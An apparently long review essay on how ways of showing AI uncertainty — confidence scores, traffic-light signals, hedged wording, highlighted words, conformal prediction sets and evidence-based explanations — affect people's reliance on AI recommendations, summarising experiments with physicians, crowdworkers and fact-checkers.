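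The worst classifier also had the highest calibration error, so the experiment does not establish whether the damage came from its misleading scores or its low accuracy. The shading also showed the runners-up as well as the strength of the top answer, and some of the extra changes may have been switches to those runners-up. The regressions, as the paper describes them, adjust for how distorted each image was but not for each person making 192 decisions. With 20 to 24 people in each group, a few unusual participants could therefore move the results more than the reported confidence intervals suggest.

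*Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023) found a benefit in a similar task where the system was much better than the people. The 201 online participants identified the plant or animal in 32 photographs, choosing from six labels. They answered alone, then saw the same labels ranked by the system and answered again. For 102 of them, each ranked label also had a percentage and a coloured bar: green above 75%, yellow from 51% to 75%, orange from 26% to 50% and red at 25% or below.

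| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Participants before seeing the recommendations | 36% |
| With ranked labels only | 52% |
| With ranked labels, percentages and colours | 57% |
| System's first label | 59% |

The percentages and colours raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Most of the gain came from the plants, which participants knew less about (46% against 53%). The difference for animals was not statistically significant. Participants' confidence in their own answers hardly changed, so on average they were less overconfident with the scores.

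The confidence scores may have made people more discerning, or people may just have followed the system more often. The figures fit both explanations equally well. Anyone who always chose the system's first label would have scored 59%, so people could have gained 5 points just by choosing it more often. The standard deviation of participants' results also fell from 9 points to 5, as one would expect if more of them were choosing the same labels. They spent about 10 seconds on each image with or without the confidence scores.

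The fixed colours may also have misled people in some cases. With six labels to choose from, even the best available one can have a probability of 25% or less, which gives it a red bar. The correct label had a red bar in 14 of the 32 photographs.

### When the label is right and when it misleads

Real confidence scores are partly right and partly wrong, which makes it hard to separate the effects of accurate and misleading scores. Fregosi and colleagues therefore scripted both the advice and the confidence. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered, saw a suggestion they believed came from an AI, with its confidence described as high, medium or low, and answered again. The suggestion was right on ten of the puzzles. In an earlier pilot, people working alone had solved about 26%, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing.

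On eight puzzles, the confidence label was high for right advice or low for wrong advice. On seven it was the reverse, and on five it was medium.

| | Label matched the advice | Label misled |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy after advice | +20 points | +2 points |
| Decisions counted as appropriate reliance | 47% | 25% |
| Automation bias index | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Conservatism bias index | 0.54 | 6.29 |

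The automation bias index compares how often people gave up a correct answer after wrong advice with how often they kept it. The conservatism bias index compares how often people kept a wrong answer after correct advice with how often they corrected it. A value above 1 on either index means the worse outcome was more common. By these measures, misleading confidence labels affected responses to correct advice more than responses to wrong advice. People mostly ignored correct advice labelled as low confidence, so a system that understates its confidence can lose much of the benefit of its accuracy.

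Fregosi and colleagues call the matching labels "calibrated", but they use the word differently from the ECE formula, under which a calibrated system is wrong in one in five of the cases it scores at 80%. In this experiment, matching labels always correctly indicated whether the advice was right, and misleading labels always indicated the opposite. The experiment therefore came closer to comparing perfect discrimination with perfectly reversed discrimination. Real scores will lie between these extremes, so an institution could expect improved calibration to produce a smaller effect than the 18-point gap found here.

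The experiment also had no group that saw the advice without a confidence label, so it cannot show that a label is better than none. It does show that people follow labels, and that good labels are much better than bad ones. The puzzles with matching labels were different from those with misleading ones, and everyone saw them in the same order, so differences in difficulty may account for part of the gap.

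People rated the advice as slightly more useful when the confidence label matched it (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). The paper suggests that they may have sensed the mismatches. If so, this protected them little, because they rated high-confidence advice as much more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 against 1.87). The confidence shown affected their opinion more than whether it was deserved.

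Some researchers have argued for deliberately distorting scores. Fregosi and colleagues discuss *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), in which Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou found that making a system look more confident than it was could improve people's accuracy. That is plausible where people underuse good advice, as they did in the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled. But inflated scores also make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, and a reviewer who discovers the inflation has good reason to ignore all later scores.

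### A traffic light for physicians

The second trial by Qazi and colleagues, posted as a preprint in June 2026, tested these ideas with practising doctors. Seventy-two physicians in Pakistan, all trained in using LLMs, diagnosed six written cases (vignettes). They could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 on each case. The researchers had put a clinically significant error into three of the six recommendations.

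Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations, while the other half also saw two additions, which the paper calls a nudge. The top of the panel showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind physicians that it makes mistakes. A numerical rating and a traffic light, both specific to the case, appeared beside each recommendation.

Qazi and colleagues set out in the trial's registration how the light would work. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the researchers averaged the ratings:

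- **Red:** the average was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests.
- **Orange:** the average was above that accuracy but below 100%.
- **Green:** all three models gave 100%. Standard safety warnings stayed on the screen even then.

This makes the light partly a second opinion, since two of the three raters are different models from the one that wrote the advice.

Reviewers who did not know each physician's group scored the answers with a rubric like the first trial's. Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is good evidence that the package helped under these conditions, though the interval runs from a negligible benefit to one almost as large as the damage that wrong advice did in the first trial. We can't estimate from the two trials how much of that damage the nudge undid, because the second trial had no group with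 error-free advice and used different physicians and a different version of ChatGPT.

The 7.6 points are an average over all six vignettes, so we cannot tell from them whether the uncertainty is between closer scrutiny and general distrust. The physicians may have done better on the flawed recommendations and equally well on the sound ones, or they may also have started to reject good advice. Several patterns would produce the same average. The table shows three of them, assuming that 7.6 is a plain average of the six vignettes, and what each would mean if only 5% of recommendations were flawed.

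| Change on the three error-free vignettes | Implied change on the three flawed vignettes | Average in the trial | Average if 5% of recommendations were flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 points | +12.2 points | +7.6 | +3.5 |
| 0 | +15.2 points | +7.6 | +0.8 |
| −3 points | +18.2 points | +7.6 | −1.9 |

In a hospital whose system was right 95% of the time, the nudge would leave physicians' average score unchanged if it lowered their scores on the error-free vignettes by a little under one point. A larger drop on those vignettes would lower the average.

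The signals could have made physicians either less or more likely to use sound recommendations. Green required a rating of 100% from all three models, so many sound recommendations may have appeared with an orange light, and some with a red one. If ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests were 90%, a sound recommendation with an average rating of 88% would have been red. But a high rating beside sound advice could have encouraged physicians to use it. The registration lists a comparison of the nudge's effect across the signals among its secondary objectives. A comparison between flawed and error-free vignettes would be even more useful for this question.

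The design also cannot separate the effects of the nudge's two parts, because the treated physicians got both and the others got neither. The parts probably work differently. ChatGPT's test accuracy is the same number on every case, so it can make physicians more cautious in general but, unlike the light, cannot point to the flawed recommendations. If the accuracy figure produced most of the benefit, a hospital could get that benefit from one line of text, but would then have to worry about general distrust. If the light produced most of it, the hospital would have to pay for three models to rate every recommendation. A trial with four groups (neither part, the accuracy figure alone, the light alone, both) would separate the effects, although with 72 physicians each group would have only 18.

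The planted errors probably made the colour signal look better than it would have with errors that a language model made unprompted, for two reasons. First, researchers wrote the errors into the recommendations, so GPT-5.1 was rating advice that it might never have given, and it may well have detected the alteration. Second, when a model makes a mistake unprompted, other models trained on similar material may make the same mistake and rate it highly.

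The planted errors also made the physicians better able to correct the system than they might be in practice. In Zhang's experiment, the system was unsure about cases that people also found hard. When researchers choose where the errors go, the system can fail on a case that an ordinary physician could solve, and a red light then points her to an error she can correct. In terms of the doubtful-cases example, planting errors may raise a reviewer's accuracy from 40% to 60%.

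### When the system is confidently wrong

Even with the good scores in the doubtful-cases example, the 70 cases marked 95% contain 3.5 errors, and a reviewer who follows the scores accepts all of these errors. That may be acceptable if it lets the reviewer concentrate on the other 30 cases, which contain 16.5 of the 20 errors.

The harm from relying on the scores rises quickly as they get worse. Suppose the system also gives the 95% score to half of the doubtful cases. Then 85 cases carry the high score, including 11.75 of the 20 errors, and the reviewer who gets 60% of doubtful cases right takes over only 15. The total falls from 84.5 correct decisions to 82.25. A reviewer who would otherwise reject a quarter of wrong recommendations would catch about three of those 11.75 errors, but she catches none if she trusts the score. The ECE of this system is only 0.075, half that of the better estimates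 in the puzzle task, so a system can have a reassuring calibration figure even when most of its errors carry a high score.

Errors of this kind are likely where the system has missed what makes a case hard. Poelitz and colleagues found that their models' estimates became less certain when a person described a puzzle piece vaguely, as they should. But when the set contained pieces easily confused with the right one, the error rate rose from 19% to 50% and the estimates barely changed. The score would have given a reviewer almost no sign that the task had become harder.

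In the puzzle experiment by Fregosi and colleagues, participants worked on the puzzle and recorded an answer before they saw any advice. Those who had started with the right answer gave it up more readily when wrong advice came with high confidence (an automation bias index of 0.46) than when it came with low confidence (0.14).

Seeing a system's mistakes may not be enough to teach reviewers to discount an unreliable confidence score. In the study by Tejeda Lemus and colleagues, participants learned the correct answer after each of 192 images, but those with the worst classifier still did worse when they could see its confidence. A radiologist who accepts a confident but wrong "benign" may not learn the correct answer for months or years. However, Poelitz and colleagues cite work by Rechkemmer and Yin in which the accuracy people observed affected their acceptance of advice more than the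 system's stated confidence did.

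## Uncertainty in words, in marked passages and as sets of answers

A confidence score gives one number for a whole recommendation. That may be enough for a BI-RADS grade, but a physician who reads three paragraphs from a language model next to "70%" cannot tell which sentence to doubt or what else the diagnosis might be. Other formats give her a more specific next step. A hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" gives her a reason to check the answer before using it, a mark on a doubtful word or step shows her where to start, and a set of possible answers gives her alternatives to compare.

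### Hedges

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 online participants eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people could not answer from memory. One group worked without AI. The others saw answers that the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and attributed to a fictional AI search engine. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Each answer came with links, and participants could also search the internet themselves.

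One group saw only plain answers. A second group saw answers of which half opened with a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but it seems…"). For a third group, half opened with an impersonal hedge ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge carried no information about whether the answer was right.

| | Agreed with the system | Correct overall | Minutes per question | Correct when the system was right | Correct when the system was wrong |
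|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 1.57 | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% | 2.13 | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person hedges on half | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.10 | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| Impersonal hedges on half | 77.6% | 67.9% | 2.03 | 88.7% | 40.1% |

First-person hedges significantly lowered people's agreement with the system and raised their accuracy compared with plain answers. Impersonal hedges also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but not by enough to rule out chance. Neither kind noticeably changed the time people took. People without AI did best overall, mostly because the system was right only half the time.

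When the answer in front of them was hedged, people caught more errors but also lost some right answers. That loss doesn't appear in the last two columns, where the hedged groups seem more discerning because they caught more errors without losing right answers. In the first-person group, accuracy on right answers was about 92% without a hedge and 89% with one, while accuracy on wrong answers rose from 44% to 52%. In the impersonal group, the hedge lowered accuracy by nearly 12 points on right answers (95% to 83%) and raised it by 15 on wrong ones (33% to 48%).

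By the break-even rule, a first-person hedge would help on balance only when answers are right less than about 70% of the time, and an impersonal one only when they are right less than about 57% of the time. These thresholds are rough because the estimates behind them are imprecise and the analysis by right and wrong answers was exploratory. They do suggest that hedging every answer from a good system would do more harm than good, at least if people keep reacting to each hedge in this way.

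Most of the benefit of first-person hedges also appeared on questions whose answers had no hedge. People who saw these hedges in some answers were correct on 75.7% of questions with hedged answers and 73.6% of questions with unhedged ones, while people who saw only plain answers were correct on 63.9%. Seeing occasional hedges seems to have made people more careful with all the answers.

General caution of this kind can be expected to make people reject some correct answers, as the warning in the worked example did. Participants here may have avoided this because they could look up an answer they doubted instead of rejecting it. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones, but the differences between whole groups in how they used sources were not significant. Kim and colleagues also excluded 252 of 656 responses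 under rules set in advance. If this removed careless participants unevenly across the groups, it could explain part of the gap.

An institution might also care that first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system again (2.91 on a five-point scale, against 3.25 with plain answers). It could not simply leave the hedging to the model, because language models' own expressions of doubt matched their accuracy poorly in studies by Mielke and by Zhou, which Kim and colleagues cite. A developer would have to attach hedges based on a separate score, and how well that score separates correct answers from incorrect ones would matter as much as it does for a percentage.

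### Marked words and steps

A reviewer who sees a hedge on a long answer still has to find the weak point. Highlighting is meant to make it easy to find. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* compared highlighting with two simpler changes to the same advice from GPT-4o. The researchers recruited 400 people to answer two difficult logic questions from the law-school admission test (LSAT) and estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice that was equally likely to be good or bad, and answered again.

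One group saw the advice unchanged. Another saw it with a fixed disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A third saw doubtful words in red if the model had given the token a probability below about 37%, and in pink if the probability was between about 37% and 61%. The fourth got an "implicit answer", an argument or calculation with the conclusion left out, so that people had to work out what the model was recommending.

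On the logic questions, these were the results in cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer:

| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

With unchanged advice, people followed wrong advice almost as often as right advice. Highlighting and implicit answers both significantly reduced over-reliance. People also followed less of the right advice, but neither of those drops was statistically significant. Taken at face value, highlighting lowered acceptance of wrong advice by 18 points and of right advice by 14, so it would reduce accuracy for any system that is right more than about 56% of the time. The true threshold is lower because the questions had five options, so people who rejected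 wrong advice could still choose another wrong answer.

Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio, which is surprising because its wording was the same on every answer. I would not rely much on this result, because the *p*-value was 0.04 and the researchers tested many comparisons without correcting for multiple testing. No intervention significantly changed final accuracy compared with the unchanged advice.

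 The disclaimer also had no chance to grow stale, since each person saw it four times at most.

The jar task did not support any of the three. When the researchers counted any movement towards the model's number as reliance, people given implicit answers followed both helpful advice (67% against 91%) and harmful advice (57% against 85%) less often than people who saw the advice unchanged. They also spent almost twice as long on the advice, relative to their first attempt, as the unchanged group. People can rework a logic question from its text, but many of the beans were hidden, so a sceptical participant had little to check. That fits the pattern in the medical questions, where caution helped people who could look things up.

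Highlighting may also have failed because it marked the wrong words. A word may be red only because the model had several synonyms to choose from. *Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues that supports this. Marking the parts of the code most likely to be wrong made programmers more efficient, while marks based on the model's token probabilities did not help.

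Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested how finely a display should break down uncertainty. They gave 192 people, nearly all graduates, eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini. Half of the answers were wrong. Everyone saw the same answer text. One group saw no uncertainty, one saw a single percentage for the whole answer, and one saw every word shaded according to its token probability. The last group also saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage.

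| | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when the model was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score for the answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| A score for each argument | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shading on each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

No display significantly changed accuracy. Word shading, the most fine-grained display, made people agree with the model more often, by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. (The percentages in the paper's table and text differ slightly, but both show agreement rising for right and wrong answers.) Perhaps a mostly unshaded answer reassured people. Some participants used the shading to decide what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

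People who saw the diagram searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% for people who saw no uncertainty, and they also clicked fewer links. Villavicencio and colleagues treat this as a risk, because people may have relied on the diagram instead of outside sources. But people with the diagram searched on 34% of questions where the model was wrong and only 16% of those where it was right, so they seem to have skipped searches mainly when there was no error to find. People who saw a single score also reported using internet searches more often when the model was wrong (51% against 40%). Among people who saw word shading or no uncertainty, checking did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

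Yet people with the diagram still accepted wrong answers as often as people who saw no uncertainty. Directing people to the right question does not help if they can't recognise the error, and these questions were hard for laypeople. One participant reported searching the web carefully and being very confident in the results, but got half of the questions right. It is also unknown whether the marks directed people to the right part of an answer, because the experiment recorded which questions they checked but not which claims.

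### Sets of possible answers

Hedged wording and marked passages still give the reviewer a single recommendation. A prediction set instead gives a list of possible answers, which grows when the system is unsure. Conformal prediction builds such lists so that they contain the correct answer at a rate chosen in advance, called the coverage.

Suppose a hospital wants 80% coverage from a system that assigns probabilities to diagnoses. In its simplest form, the method has three steps:

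1. Take past cases with known diagnoses that the system did not learn from, and note the probability it gave to the correct diagnosis in each. In nine such cases, say, these were 95%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 45%, 30% and 10%.
2. Fix the threshold. With *n* past cases and coverage *c*, it is the *k*-th highest of these probabilities, where *k* is (*n* + 1) × *c*, rounded up. Here *k* is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is 30%.
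3. For each new patient, list every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%.

| | Pneumonia | Bronchitis | Heart failure | Set shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 92% | 5% | 3% | Pneumonia |
| Patient B | 48% | 37% | 15% | Pneumonia, bronchitis |
| Patient C | 35% | 33% | 32% | All three |

The guarantee comes from counting possible rankings. If new patients resemble past ones, the probability the system gives to a new patient's correct diagnosis is equally likely to rank in any of ten places alongside the nine past values, and it reaches the threshold in eight of them. The guarantee holds even if the system's probabilities are badly calibrated, which makes the method attractive. It fails if the patients change, for instance because the hospital opens a new clinic.

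Higher coverage requires larger sets. At 90% coverage, the threshold in the example drops to 10%, and Patient B's set grows to all three diagnoses. A set that always contained every diagnosis would have perfect coverage, but the physician would learn nothing from it.

The guarantee is also an average over all patients. Among 100 patients, sets with 90% coverage might contain the correct diagnosis for 67 of the 70 given a single answer and 23 of the 30 given longer lists. The three wrong single answers look the same as the 67 correct ones, so sets do not eliminate confident mistakes.

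*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) suggests that when several answers fit the available information, a set may convey this better than a top answer with a confidence score. But it also argues that the best way to use a set is "underdefined". A physician who sees "pneumonia, bronchitis" does not know which is more likely, or how likely both are to be wrong for this patient. She could choose between the two, or overrule the list because she has noticed something the system did not account for.

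A hospital could forbid diagnoses outside the set, but accuracy could then be no higher than the coverage rate. Whether the ban helps depends on how often the doctor is right when she goes outside the set, compared with how often she would be right for the same patients if kept to it. Suppose she would go outside the set for 15 patients in 100 and diagnose three of them correctly. If she would diagnose five of those 15 correctly when kept to the set, the ban adds two correct diagnoses. A specialist who went outside the set only with good reason might do better without the ban.

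*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which conformal sets helped people make better decisions. Some participants worked without help, some saw a fixed-length list of the model's top answers, and some saw conformal sets. Both kinds of list came from the same model and contained the correct answer equally often, so any difference in their effect would have to come from the way conformal sets shrink on easy cases and grow on hard ones.

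That is encouraging, but the experiment's three groups did not include one that saw a single recommendation with a confidence score, so it does not show whether an institution should replace its scores with sets. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* still found no clear account of how sets change decisions compared with other displays of uncertainty. Researchers would also need new measures of reliance, because a reviewer cannot simply accept or reject a list of three diagnoses. The closest equivalent of over-reliance is giving up a correct diagnosis because the list omits it.

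### Whether it helps to say why

Systems can be uncertain for different reasons. A program might value a house at between $300,000 and $500,000. The range may be wide because the program has data on few similar houses (epistemic uncertainty), or because the prices of such houses vary a great deal even when the recorded facts are the same (aleatoric uncertainty). More examples would reduce epistemic uncertainty, but only new kinds of facts, such as the state of the roof, could reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

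Holstein and colleagues tested whether the reason for an AI's uncertainty affects how much people rely on its advice. In their first experiment, 80 people estimated the prices of 12 houses, saw a range from a simulated AI and revised their estimates. A tutorial told half of them that the range reflected gaps in the AI's knowledge, and the other half that it reflected variation in the data. The researchers measured the weight of advice, which is how far someone moves from their first estimate towards the middle of the AI's range, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way).

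People gave less weight to advice with wider ranges, but the stated reason for the uncertainty made no significant difference. A second experiment, with another 80 people, compared a range alone with a range plus separate ratings for the two kinds of uncertainty. Average weights were again similar (0.48 and 0.45). However, an exploratory analysis found that people who saw the separate ratings rejected advice outright more often when the uncertainty was high.

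In *More Than Confidence Scores* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2026), 240 people predicted health insurance costs with advice from a model. Showing either kind of uncertainty reduced their reliance on the advice, and showing randomness in the data reduced it more than showing gaps in the model's knowledge. Holstein's first experiment found a non-significant trend in the opposite direction, so there is no dependable rule about which reason makes people more cautious.

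It isn't obvious that the reason should affect the weight at all. If a person's errors and the system's are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight for the system's estimate is

*w* = *e*ₚ² / (*e*ₚ² + *e*ₛ²),

where *e*ₚ is the person's typical error and *e*ₛ the system's. Someone who is typically off by 20% should give a weight of 0.8 to a system that is off by 10%, and 0.2 to one that is off by 40%. Only the size of the error matters, whatever caused it. By that standard, the participants who ignored the labels were behaving sensibly.

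The reason for the uncertainty matters more for what the reviewer does next. If the system has seen few similar houses, a valuer who has sold dozens of them may well do better. If prices vary because of factors missing from the records, she should visit the house or accept that nobody can give a precise figure. Holstein's participants had no such options, since they all worked from the same four facts about each house. Experiments of this kind can't show whether knowing the reason would help a reviewer who could act on it.

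People may infer a reason for a system's uncertainty even when the display gives none. In the medical-question experiment by Kim and colleagues, 21% of people who saw "I'm not sure" attributed the uncertainty to the system's own limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw "It's not clear". Those who saw "It's not clear" more often attributed it to a hard question or conflicting sources.

Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025) report the closest test with clinicians in *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*. They gave 101 healthcare professionals and advanced medical students diagnostic recommendations with no information about uncertainty, a moderate amount or a large amount. Both amounts gave participants a more accurate picture of the system and improved their mental workload, and these two changes statistically accounted for more appropriate reliance. They conclude that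 a moderate amount works best. However, they randomised the display but not participants' understanding or workload, so another factor that varied with these could explain the link to reliance.

A fuller explanation can identify the sources of uncertainty in a particular case. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations of this kind with ordinary ones in a fact-checking task. For each of eight claims, 208 online participants saw a language model's verdict, a certainty percentage and, if they clicked, the two documents behind the verdict. The ordinary explanations gave reasons for the verdict. The uncertainty explanations described where the documents agreed or conflicted and how that affected the model's certainty. A control version only restated the verdict and the percentage.

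In early trials, people judging whether a claim was true often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers therefore asked participants to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, and gave them five minutes per claim. This choice is close to the one an uncertainty display is meant to support, but the design made it easy to be cautious, because participants faced no penalty for the extra work when they asked for more research on a correct verdict.

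Warren and colleagues had expected explanations of uncertainty to be more useful than explanations of the verdict and to reduce over-reliance. Instead, participants overwhelmingly called the documents the most useful source, regardless of whether the AI was right, how certain it was or which explanation they saw. They found explanations most helpful when the AI was correct or highly certain, which is when reviewers least need a reason to doubt it.

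An explanation of uncertainty can also be wrong. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that an explanation may be readable and persuasive without matching how the model reached its decision. A reviewer who reads that two documents conflict can open them to check, but participants in the fact-checking experiment did this less often when they had an explanation to read. They did go back to the documents when the explanation seemed thin or flawed.

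## Showing evidence for and against the recommendation

In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, one claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart and never generate as much energy as went into building it. The system's verdict was "false". Some participants saw an explanation that the claim came from a distorted quotation. Everyone could open the documents behind the verdict and look for the original wording. In the original, a poorly placed windmill may never generate that much energy, but one on a good site could do so in three years or less.

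The explanation gives an argument for the verdict. The documents are source material that a reader can use to test that argument. The remark about poorly placed windmills is evidence for the opposite verdict, because it implies that the claim is true of some windmills. A display can include any of these without the others, and most systems that explain their verdicts show only the argument.

An argument for the recommendation can persuade a reviewer without helping her judge whether the recommendation is right, because a language model will write one for a wrong answer as readily as for a right one. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time and she finds 80% of its arguments convincing, whether the answer is right or wrong. When she finds an argument convincing, the chance that the answer is right is still 80%. If she found only 40% of the arguments for wrong answers convincing, a convincing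 argument would raise that chance to 89% and an unconvincing one would lower it to 57%. The arguments' usefulness therefore depends on how much less convincing she finds those for wrong answers, and a fluent model can make that difference small.

People can also feel informed when they are not. Tim Miller, a computer scientist, cites experiments in which people became overconfident after reading explanations, even ones with no useful content. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites another experiment, in which people who saw how a model reached its prediction were less likely to notice its large errors.

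### Checking has to be easier than solving

Most people need a long time to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but they can check the answer "89 and 97" with one multiplication. An explanation that gives a reviewer a similarly quick way to check an algorithm's output lets her catch an error she could not have avoided on her own.

Many explanations don't make an answer easier to check. A system might predict a high price for a house and list its build quality and central location as reasons. The reviewer can confirm both, but she has to value the house herself to know whether they outweigh its age. Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations help when people can use them to confirm or reject the answer. Even then, people may decide that the check isn't worth the effort.

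*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports two experiments on withholding part of an explanation to make people think. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone saw a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full explanation.

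Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with none, but full explanations reduced it more. In both tasks, people can check the output themselves, by adding up the links in a path or applying a grammar rule, so a partial explanation may omit information they need for the check. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from the explanations, so some reviewers may have gained little despite the average improvement.

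### Documents and explanations in fact-checking

In Warren and colleagues' experiment, the documents could settle many of the claims, and the system was right about half of them. The table shows how often participants used the system's verdict instead of asking for more research, and how many opened every document.

| | No explanation | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty |
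|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Opened every document | 83% | 57% | 55% |

Participants distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well, and explanations made no significant difference. These averages imply a *d′* of about 1.0 in every group. People who read an explanation of the verdict used the verdict slightly more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, but this could be due to chance.

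Sun, a member of the team, reports the hypothesis that people would use the evidence more when they had no explanation. People without an explanation did open more documents, but the share of decisions that participants said they based on the evidence was similar in all three groups (65% to 71%). Some people evidently felt able to judge the evidence from the explanation or from one document. Others used the explanation and documents together, and reported spotting errors in the system's logic when the two did not match.

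Nearly two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three of the 208 opened none. In earlier experiments with links to outside sources, people opened them only 10% to 28% of the time. Warren and colleagues put the documents on the same screen as the verdict, which made checking much easier. But they paid participants for the task, and a busy reviewer may not read as much.

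Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence enabled people to evaluate the system successfully. That is plausible, but every group had the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much the documents helped. Comparing these groups with one that received the verdict and explanation but no documents would have shown this.

Documents can mislead too. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and participants tried to guess how reliable each one was from its format and language. Some took statistics as a sign of a respectable source. A reviewer who opens the source might therefore still accept a wrong recommendation if the document supporting it is full of numbers.

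People who trusted the system less also used the documents more (a correlation of −0.29). Participants answered the trust questions after the task, so this may be because people who checked found errors and lost trust, rather than because distrust made them check.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2024), Si, Goyal and colleagues asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims were true, using search results or a language model's explanations. People with explanations worked faster than those with search results and were about as accurate, but they relied too much on the explanations when these were wrong. When the model argued both that a claim was true and that it was false, people over-relied less, yet they did not significantly outperform those with search results. The model is long out of date, but readers who are shown both sides, and so aren't pushed toward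 one, still have to work out which argument is sound.

### Miller's proposal to drop the verdict

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposed a larger change, which he calls evaluative AI. He illustrates it with two hypothetical friends who have good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you raise, but never gives an answer. Miller argues that decision support behaves like Bluster and should behave like Prudence.

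At one of Miller's talks, only three people in an audience of more than 100 preferred Bluster. That shows the idea's appeal, but people do not always prefer what helps them. Miller cites an experiment in which participants least liked the designs that best reduced over-reliance.

Miller's main argument is that evidence for and against a possible answer bears directly on the question a reviewer is trying to answer, while an explanation of the software's answer raises a second question. For example, a radiologist wants to know whether a mass is malignant. If the software grades it 4 and explains the grade, she also has to judge whether the software reasoned well. Providing evidence for and against each possibility also fits how experts work, according to research by Gary Klein and colleagues that Miller builds on. Experts use intuition to narrow the possibilities to a few, then consider these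 one at a time, and good decision makers look for evidence against each as well as for it.

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) gives the example of a system that helps a doctor diagnose a skin lesion. The system rules out unlikely conditions and leaves several plausible ones, such as melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis. For each, it lists the features of the lesion that support the diagnosis and those that contradict it, and leaves the decision to the doctor.

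Miller limits the proposal to infrequent decisions of medium or high stakes, where an accountable person has time to explore. It probably would not apply to a radiologist working through a long list of screening mammograms.

He expects over-reliance to fall because there is no recommendation to follow. However, the evidence still comes from a model, and the first experimental test shows how it can point to an answer as clearly as a recommendation would.

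### A recommendation inside the evidence

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, had people decide whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Their system measured how far each fact about a house supported each price, using a quantity called the weight of evidence:

woe(*h* | *x*) = log [*P*(*x* | *h*) / *P*(*x* | not *h*)]

Here *h* is a possible answer and *x* is a fact. Suppose 60% of high-priced houses are very well built, compared with 20% of other houses. Good construction then has a weight of log 3, or about +1.1, in favour of a high price. If 10% of high-priced houses are old, compared with 40% of the others, old age has a weight of log ¼, or about −1.4. For a well-built old house, the two weights add up to about −0.3, which is slight evidence against a high price.

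If all the answers were equally likely to begin with, the model can recommend the one with the highest total weight. Anyone who sees all the weights can therefore work out roughly what it would have recommended. The reviewer adds something only if she questions the weights. Le and colleagues let her do this by multiplying the weight of each fact by the importance she gives it, so a dermatologist could give dense hair in a photograph of a skin lesion a weight of zero.

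In the experiment, 302 people each chose among three possible prices for 12 houses, using six facts about each house. The model was right about half of the houses. One group saw the price the model recommended and the evidence about that price. A second group saw the same evidence without the recommendation, so they did not know which price the evidence was about. A third group saw the evidence for and against all three prices, without a recommendation.

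| | Recommendation with evidence | Evidence only, price hidden | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
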